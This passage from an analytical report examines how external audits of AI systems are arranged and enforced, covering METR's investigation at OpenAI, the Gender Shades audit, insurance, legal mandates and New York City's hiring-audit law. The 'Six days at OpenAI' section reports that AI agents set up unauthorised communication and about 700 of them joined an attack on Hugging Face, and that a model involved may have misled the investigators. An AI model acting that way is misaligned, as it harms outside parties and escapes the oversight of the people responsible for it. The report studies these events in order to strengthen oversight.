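An outside auditor gets only the access the company agrees to, unless a law gives the auditor a right of access. The contract can set a short deadline, limit the questions and give the company some control over the report.

The audits of two hiring-tool vendors, pymetrics and HireVue, show how much the terms of outside audits can differ. Wilson and colleagues (2021) examined only one pymetrics product, but their contract was public and barred the company from editing their findings. ORCAA's report on HireVue included no assurance that HireVue was barred from editing it.

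The pymetrics contract still let the company protect proprietary information, and the effect of that exception depends on who decides what is proprietary. Because the terms were published, scholars knew about the researchers' ties to pymetrics and could question them. A lack of similar criticism of another audit would not show that it was more independent.

#### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

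The agreement covered seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already suggested for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators were not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or what OpenAI planned to do about it. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but could not determine whether the company had been careless.

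The investigators initially had two days. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much larger set, chosen by a simpler search, which brought the total to about 1,300. The extra time let them correct some basic mistakes. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

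METR tested the selection by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcripts that had produced them. From this it estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the main message board. Auditors of other companies could use a similar check to detect missing records, if the company gives them two sets of data that should match.

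According to The Decoder, METR believes that a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators spoke to nine researchers and read the transcripts, but could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating it may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant outsiders could not test how the model would behave in a similar situation.

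OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators stated that, apart from the cuts noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

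METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its choices during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. This is direct evidence that the hope of future access can influence an unpaid auditor. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the incident, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

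The investigation was quick for an external one. Work began 16 days after the period under study ended, and the report came out four weeks later. An outside team can evidently respond fast when a company wants it to, but in this case OpenAI decided when the team could come and what it could ask.

#### Who has the last word on the report

Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Some experts wanted more than a promise, and a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

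Despite their promises, both companies sought significant control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both held this position until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

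Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But a firm new to its models must submit its reports for Anthropic's approval during a learning period. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators may mention any large cuts.

The anonymous accounts describe negotiations, and the final contracts may have better terms. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it can block some reports. Its reason has some merit, because a new evaluator may misunderstand a complicated system. Brundage and colleagues would address that risk without a veto, by giving companies a formal chance to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

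### Why companies limit access, and what could reassure them

Companies mainly cite trade secrets, security and privacy as reasons to restrict outside auditors. An evaluator who works inside one developer could take that developer's methods to a rival. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial to their business can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, details of how a developer trained its model may be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model deceives people.

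The security concern is well founded. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, and auditors can be targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to its account for public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses while a faulty database was exposed to the internet. The database contained some results from private models, which should not have been stored there. METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained those results.

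Both incidents support better security at audit firms, but not necessarily less access. The stolen key gave access only to public models because METR keeps them separate from sensitive material. Casper and colleagues also argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because developers regularly hire each other's staff.

#### On-site review

Auditors can work in a secure room at the company, so that a model's weights never leave the building. Other fields already let outsiders inspect sites that hold more dangerous secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear facilities.

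The AI companies are discussing having employees watch the evaluators work, according to Reuters. Brundage and colleagues want the tests hidden from the company, which could otherwise prepare its next model to pass them. A compromise might be to search evaluators when they leave and log what they copy, without recording their questions. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. That would protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on one company and require more experts, who are scarce.

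#### Remote and tiered access

Auditors can sometimes examine a model's internals without having a copy of the model. The developer can provide a connection that runs the auditor's analysis on the model and returns the results without letting anyone copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They also describe a system in which auditors design tests on mock versions of the model and its data, then submit them to be run on the real ones. For the hiring tool, this could keep real applicants' personal details private. But if the vendor runs the tests, the auditor has to trust it not to change the results.

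Secure hardware could help with that by hiding the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access for internal auditors. It would also suit external auditors, because it gives the most sensitive material to the fewest people. Publication can also be tiered, with the full report going to the board and sometimes a regulator, and a shorter version to the public. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company could get a more favorable report by withholding information.

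#### Safe harbours for researchers

A researcher without a contract who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions may be breaking its terms of use, even if the aim is to report the fault. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. A legal safe harbour is a promise, from the company or in law, not to punish people for testing in good faith.

Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for researchers and auditors, provided they follow established good practice. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a gap in liability, since an overly broad safe harbour could protect a careless tester who leaked users' data. A safe harbour would be most useful to researchers whom no company would hire. They could publish without asking permission but would still have only black-box access.

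## What gives an external audit its effect

The Gender Shades audit tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether somebody is a man or a woman. It probably led large companies to repair their products, although the researchers had no contract, no legal powers and only black-box access. If it did, an external audit can have an effect without an enforced mandate.

### What the companies named in Gender Shades did

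In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on photographs of members of parliament from six countries. About 46 per cent of the people pictured had darker skin, compared with as few as 5 per cent in other widely used collections of faces. All three products did badly on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the companies their paper in December 2017 with the names removed. They published it with the names two months later, and the New York Times covered it.

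In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
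|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5 points |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

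The comparison's main weakness is that nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as much from a worse starting point, in which case naming companies made no difference. The comparison also covers only five companies, which the researchers did not choose at random. They picked Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the audit probably influenced at least what those two fixed, and perhaps how soon.

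The repairs were also narrow. The US standards institute, NIST, later examined 189 algorithms, most of them for matching faces to identities, and found that many produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM reported a new error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers its software gave with more than 99 per cent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. To reduce its errors, IBM also collected photos of more varied faces from the photo site Flickr without the consent of the people pictured.

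Gender Shades had several advantages that other audits may lack. Anyone could buy access to the software, and the results were easy to understand. The audit named three rivals at once, so each had to worry that the others would improve first. The companies seem to have fixed the problem largely with better training data, which also made their products more accurate overall. The hiring-tool vendor, by contrast, may sell only to employers, which would make its tool harder for researchers to test, and removing a bias could mean rebuilding the product.

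A voluntary audit can also lapse, because nobody is required to repeat it. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer provides the original photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them. It has released the original test results instead. Researchers can study how the products performed in 2017, but they can't simply download the same test and run it on current products.

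### Pressure from customers, insurers and courts

#### Customers and public buyers

In other industries, customers have made voluntary audits worth paying for. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its certificate if buyers avoid products without one. A similar market is beginning to form in AI. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, had them certified under AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), after 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. ElevenLabs advertises the certificate, so it evidently expects customers to care. The certificate is weaker evidence of an audit's effect than a before-and-after test like the one on Gender Shades, because a product can pass without anybody having improved it.

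The people harmed by an AI system also aren't always its customers. Employers buy hiring tools, for example, but the applicants those tools wrongly reject have no contract to cancel. Some frontier developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, have put little emphasis on selling products. Protofect, a commenter quoted by NTIA, thought companies had little incentive to commission external audits unless the law or their clients demanded them.

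Governments are large customers, so they could require audits of the AI they buy without passing a general mandate. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for AI used in fields such as health and defence, with a required level of assurance and accredited auditors, but it remains a proposal. New York City already makes its police department disclose the surveillance technology it uses. This can help auditors decide where to look, but it does not require an audit. Procurement rules would not cover developers that don't sell to the government.

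#### Insurers

An insurer could charge less for a system that has passed an audit, much as drivers may pay less to insure a car with airbags. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC makes this comparison and bases its prices partly on how safe a system proves to be. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to have an active insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. Audits and insurance are therefore already linked, but on a small scale, and AIUC has a commercial interest in both.

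Much of the insurance industry is trying to avoid the risk instead. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that more insurers are asking US state regulators for permission to use three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from commercial liability policies. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which this omission could lead to disputed claims.

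An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to ask for an audit of it. An uninsured company would have to pay for any harm itself, which could make it more careful, but only if it expects somebody to sue and win. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on the insurers' requests quickly so that everyone knows who bears the risk. They expect insurance to work better for everyday failures of AI products than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

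#### Courts

Lawsuits have given outside investigators some influence. In 2020 Britain's Home Office said it would abandon a visa algorithm after the campaign group Foxglove sued. Raji and colleagues report in *Outsider Oversight* that civil rights groups needed a legal settlement to get access to Facebook's advertising system and study whether it discriminated.

An external audit may need the backing of an enforced law, but not necessarily one that requires audits. A court can enforce a law against discrimination, for example, and an outside auditor's findings can be evidence in the case. Such lawsuits are more useful against biased hiring than against a model that might help with a cyberattack, because courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm and can prove it.

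The threat of a lawsuit could also encourage audits, since a company could use an audit to show that it had taken reasonable care. But the same threat can discourage companies from being audited, as Cathy O'Neil found with potential clients.

### The case for a mandate

Companies have also made legal threats against outside investigators. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition software, subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. A legal right of access could protect such investigators.

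*Outsider Oversight* compares AI audits with established schemes in finance, health, transport and environmental protection. All of those schemes give auditors some way to access confidential information, and nearly all have specific standards. Raji and colleagues consider poor access the greatest weakness of AI auditing. They also warn that an external audit may differ little from an internal one if the company controls it and has few obligations afterwards.

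The paper deliberately does not say whether legislation or self-regulation should bring about the reforms it recommends. The argument for legislation is strongest when a company refuses to cooperate, because self-regulation depends on its consent. A mandate can also stop careless companies from undercutting careful ones by saving the cost of an audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, leaders of the early aviation industry supported a US safety law in 1926 because they thought aircraft could not succeed commercially without one. The United States did not require drug makers to get approval before selling a medicine until after 1937, when a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people.

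#### What a working mandate needs

A law that merely tells companies to get an audit leaves a reluctant one many ways out. To close them, a mandate needs nine links:

| Link | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| A clear duty | The vendor argues that the law does not cover its tool, or that a short self-review counts as an audit |
| A trigger the company can't decide for itself | The vendor declares its tool exempt, and nobody outside knows that an audit was due |
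| A qualified auditor | An honest auditor misses the bias |
| Access | The auditor judges only what the vendor chose to show |
| A standard | Two auditors disagree, and the vendor quotes the kinder one |
| A report | Applicants, employers and the regulator never learn of the finding |
| A regulator that checks | Missing and false reports go unnoticed |
| A penalty | The regulator discovers a breach and the vendor carries on |
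| A duty to repair | The vendor publishes a bad result and keeps selling the tool |

A mandate can be unreliable even when each link it depends on is fairly reliable. If each of the nine links worked 90 per cent of the time and failed independently of the others, all nine would work at once only 39 per cent of the time (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). The 90 per cent figure is invented, and real failures would often be related. For example, a regulator with no money will probably neither check reports nor punish anyone.

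Under New York City's law on hiring tools, companies largely control whether an audit is triggered. An alternative is to let complaints trigger audits. Complaints about nursing homes, for instance, have predicted how well the homes did at later inspections. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about the state of their streets, and job applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists.

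Auditors need training as well as independence. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. There is less evidence for compulsory licences. Several studies found that changing the licensing rules for accountants had no meaningful effect on quality.

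External auditors need access to things the company did not prepare. A study of PricewaterhouseCoopers' monitoring found that its audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards around the time of inspections. The hiring-tool vendor could prepare similarly if it knew which week the auditor would test its product.

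The evidence on publishing audit results is mixed. One study found that food businesses followed safety rules better when their inspection results had to be public, while others found that similar schemes had no effect. Restaurant grades became inflated, and grading took inspectors' time away from worse hazards. Raji and colleagues suggest a register with summaries of every audit, open to the public or to approved readers. They also describe a compromise from American accounting, in which the oversight board keeps certain defects in an audit firm's work confidential if the firm corrects them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the defects, though its clients may not learn about them in the meantime.

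Even a mandate with most of these links can produce false reports if it lacks proper checks, as Gujarat's pollution audits did. Checks also matter after the audit, because a mandate that ends with the first report can miss problems that continue. Repeated outside studies found that Facebook was still showing job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way after it had said it would stop.

### When ignoring a mandate pays

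A simple model from economics shows how the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty work together. Let *p* be the probability that the regulator catches a company that breaks the law, *F* the penalty and *C* the cost of compliance. A company that cares only about money complies when

*p* × *F* > *C*

Suppose an audit of the hiring tool costs $50,000 and removing the bias costs $150,000, so full compliance costs $200,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

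| Chance of being caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 million | $100,000 | Ignore the law |
| 30% | $1 million | $300,000 | Comply |
| 10% | $3 million | $300,000 | Comply |
| 1% | $10 million | $100,000 | Ignore the law |

In this model, a $10 million penalty has the same effect as a $1 million penalty that the regulator imposes ten times as often.

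The result also depends on what the law punishes. Suppose it punishes only a missing audit, with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty. The vendor will spend $50,000 on the audit to avoid an expected penalty of $100,000. It will leave the bias in place, because removing it costs another $150,000 and brings no legal benefit. With the same 10 per cent chance of being caught, the law would need a separate penalty of more than $1.5 million for failing to repair the tool to change that decision. The vendor might also look for a lenient auditor who would find nothing to repair.

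The model leaves out a lot. Managers rarely know the real chance of being caught, and some obey the law because they think they should. A small vendor may go bankrupt before it can pay a large fine, so raising the fine would have no effect on it. Courts may also hesitate to impose a penalty that seems disproportionate.

Publicity is another omission, but it is easy to add. If *R* is the value of the customers and goodwill that a company expects to keep by complying, the condition becomes

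*p* × *F* + *R* > *C*

This fits Gender Shades fairly well. The audit carried no legal penalty, but it publicly embarrassed three competitors, and all of them could probably afford better training data. For a frontier developer, *C* can be much larger than the auditor's fee because it includes revenue lost to a delayed release. Publicity alone is less likely to be enough in that case, especially if outsiders can't see the problem.

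### Mandates that arrive before standards

Critics of compulsory audits say that nobody yet knows what a good one looks like. HRPA, a human resources association, told NTIA that outside audits should not be required in employment because "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for bias did not exist. It added that audits could be burdensome and deepen mistrust of the tools. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, said outside audits were an immature way to detect harmful bias. Both groups' members would probably have to pay for such audits, but scholars who want more accountability share some of their concerns.

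*AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (Goodman and Trehu, 2022) warns that a vague audit can make a company look responsible without making it so. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini) points out that the field lacks a clear definition of an audit and widely used standards. Customers therefore learn very little from the word "audited". *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches can even do harm. A weak audit may be worse than none if it replaces tests that an employer would otherwise have run on its hiring tool.

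Even a sound test can be falsely reassuring. Clearview AI described its face recognition as "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim did not cover where Clearview got its photographs, which was the subject of legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union.

In fields with existing law, Raji and colleagues suggest that auditors check for violations of specific provisions. An auditor asked whether an advertising platform is "biased" could spend months deciding what the word means. It is easier to check whether the platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. A mandate for hiring tools could begin with equally narrow questions and add others as methods improve. However, companies may concentrate on whatever the audit measures. Farley and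 Lansang would have standards cover a system's data, its model and how people use it, which would leave fewer gaps but make each audit larger.

Waiting for perfect standards before doing audits may delay those standards, because auditors learn what to measure partly by doing audits. Gender Shades, for example, influenced a draft industry standard on facial analysis. NTIA argues that requiring independent evaluations gives people a reason to develop better ones. It also lists ways to keep the cost down, such as a shared body for writing standards and help for companies that have to comply. The argument is plausible, but a law that specified the first tests in detail could make them hard to replace.

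Accounting research suggests that the amount of detail in auditing standards matters. Auditors in Belgium made fewer mistakes and became more independent after the country moved to more rule-based standards. But other studies found that very detailed rules encouraged auditors to apply them mechanically and made them worse at handling unusual cases. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" that could update standards faster than a legislature and withdraw accreditation from firms that do poor work. The government would keep final approval. Manheim and colleagues also favour standards boards, and think industry-led standards lack credibility.

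Standards are a harder problem for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues note that current rules mostly require developers to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had fully followed a policy that was too weak. Some researchers propose that governments set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies work out how to stay below it. That would give auditors a better standard to check against, if the risk could be measured.

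Until then, a law can at least avoid giving companies more legal protection than their audits justify. One proposal would protect frontier developers from some lawsuits if they agreed to be audited. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. If the hiring-tool vendor had such protection, an applicant who could prove that the tool had discriminated might still lose in court because the vendor had passed an audit that did not cover that kind of bias.

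## New York City's hiring audit law and its weak enforcement

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021 and, after two delays, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. The city has now required external audits of hiring tools for more than three years, but employers have published few of them and the DCWP has rarely enforced the law.

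### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their website, along with the date they began using the tool. They must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that the tool will be used and tell them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but employers don't have to offer one.

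These duties fall on the employer, not on the vendor that built the tool, though the vendor may arrange an audit for its customers. Several employers can share one audit if each has given the auditor data from its own use of the tool, and an employer that has never used the tool can rely on other employers' data.

An auditor counts as independent if it can judge the tool impartially and had no part in developing, distributing or using it. It can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a direct or significant indirect financial interest in either. However, the audited company still pays the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors.

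The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, as is each failure to give notice. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for 365 days. Missing notices could raise the total, but the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by tool, by applicant or by job posting.

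The law sets no penalty for a bad audit result. The department's guidance says that employers do not have to take any specific action after an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's own anti-discrimination laws.

### How the impact ratio works

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

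impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool passes 50 of the men and 45 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the women's impact ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.90. Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not adopt this rule of thumb.

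Now suppose that another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor has to report how many there were but leaves them out of the calculation, and the city forbids auditors to guess. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, show how much such gaps could matter. If the tool selected *s* of the *n* people known to belong to a group, and *x* people are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example, that gives:

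| The 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 45/100 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All women, all rejected | 45/120 = 37.5% | 0.75 |
| All women, all selected | 65/120 = 54.2% | 1.08 |

If a tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. But few employers interview everyone in the top half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the official ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00, even if the top 20 consists of 15 men and 5 women. For an employer that interviews only those 20, the ratio is 0.33.

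One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores "culture fit". Of 16 Hispanic men, 12 scored above the median, compared with 3 of 12 Asian women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The sample is so small that one more high-scoring Asian woman would have raised the ratio to 0.44. Even with a large sample, an employer could have published this result and kept using the tool without breaching Local Law 144.

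### How employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on its score or recommendation alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

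The law might cover only one of two employers that buy the same tool from the same vendor, depending on how they use it. In *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law*, the law firm Fisher Phillips says employers can properly consider themselves exempt if human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Tools that search a bank of résumés or invite people to apply are also exempt, because those people haven't yet applied for a particular job.

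Employers make this decision themselves and don't have to report it to anyone. They may also get it wrong in good faith, since managers may not know how much a score influences them. If recruiters reject nearly everyone with a low score, the score probably outweighs everything else, regardless of the company's written policy.

### Counting the audits

Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that an early search found published results from five companies. Wright and colleagues searched more systematically in October and November 2023. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search as job applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 posted an audit report and 12 posted a notice.

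The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have had an audit and withheld the result, sent its notices by email, or put the documents where nobody could find them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

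The researchers emailed employers to check their results, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

The 5 per cent figure describes only the employers sampled, not the whole city. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study, which probably raised the count.

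Surprisingly few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below 0.8. Hiring tools may be that even-handed, but employers may also publish good audits and hide bad ones. Before the study began, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool.

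### What the auditors said

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors for a companion study, *Auditing Work*. According to Wright and colleagues, people in the industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have impact ratios below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to publish it. These accounts are based on memory rather than counts, and auditors benefit if people believe that most tools need checking. But auditors know about unpublished audits, which researchers can't find by searching public websites.

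Gerchick and colleagues report from the interviews that the auditors also had serious trouble getting the data they needed. The law's design makes this likely. The duty falls on employers, but the vendor usually holds the model and its training data, and the law gives the auditor no right to see either. Some auditors worried that the rules are so open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most flattering data.

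Groves and colleagues also studied the public comments on the draft rules. They found that industry lobbying had helped shape the definition of a covered tool and keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for each combination of tool and job as one audit. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. But that software doesn't always include AI, and employers may give its output little weight, so the gap doesn't measure how many companies broke the law.

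The audits themselves had many problems:

| What the researchers found | How common it was |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the city's formula rules out | 54% of audits |
| No date of first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits |
| Race or sex unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| Test data used instead of records of real applicants | 16% of reports |

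The 53 per cent is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, while the earlier study's nine out of 386 is a count of individual ratios, so both findings can be true. One of the city's sample audits contains 23 ratios, and a single low one would put it in the 53 per cent. The later study also covers many more audits.

The missing data could change the results. In audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants belonged to one group. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

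Some audits used meaningless test data. In one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. Employers may use test data only when they have too few real records, but the city doesn't specify what the test data must contain.

Even audits based on real applicants may reveal little about a particular employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that appeared to share some underlying results. The rules allow employers to pool their data, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from a pooled result how the tool treated JetBlue's own applicants. The rules also don't specify, as Cen and Alur point out, whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

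The yearly deadline also does little to keep audits current as tools change. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, and some of the new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. The reports gave no version numbers, so readers could not tell whether the tool had changed. Because the rules require a new audit every year but not after an update, a vendor could rebuild its model a month after an audit and employers could go on citing the old result for another eleven months.

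### The State Comptroller's review of the department

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's policies and complaint records, and made test calls to 311, the city's public helpline. The staff also rechecked the department's own review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so their firm stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

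The department had found one breach among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. Some companies may have had more than one, and nobody has ruled on whether they broke the law. Still, a difference of opinion is unlikely to explain the gap. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had not used its own Enforcement Workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

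The department had found the 32 companies through the work of Cornell and the ACLU, and all of them had published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. Employers that published nothing are probably a bigger problem.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, but 75 per cent of the test calls never reached it. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when most callers can't reach the department.

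Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, and the law's text supports the Comptroller. It lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't mention complaints.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part. It agreed to:

- publish clear instructions for complaints, train its staff and track each case
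- consult the technology office and review published audits more thoroughly
- monitor whether employers renew their audits each year
- use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations.

The agency refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process to find breaches without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the possible breaches the Comptroller had found, although it might look at some of them. These refusals matter because the reforms it accepted will mostly help with employers that have already drawn a complaint or published an audit.

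### What changed in 2026

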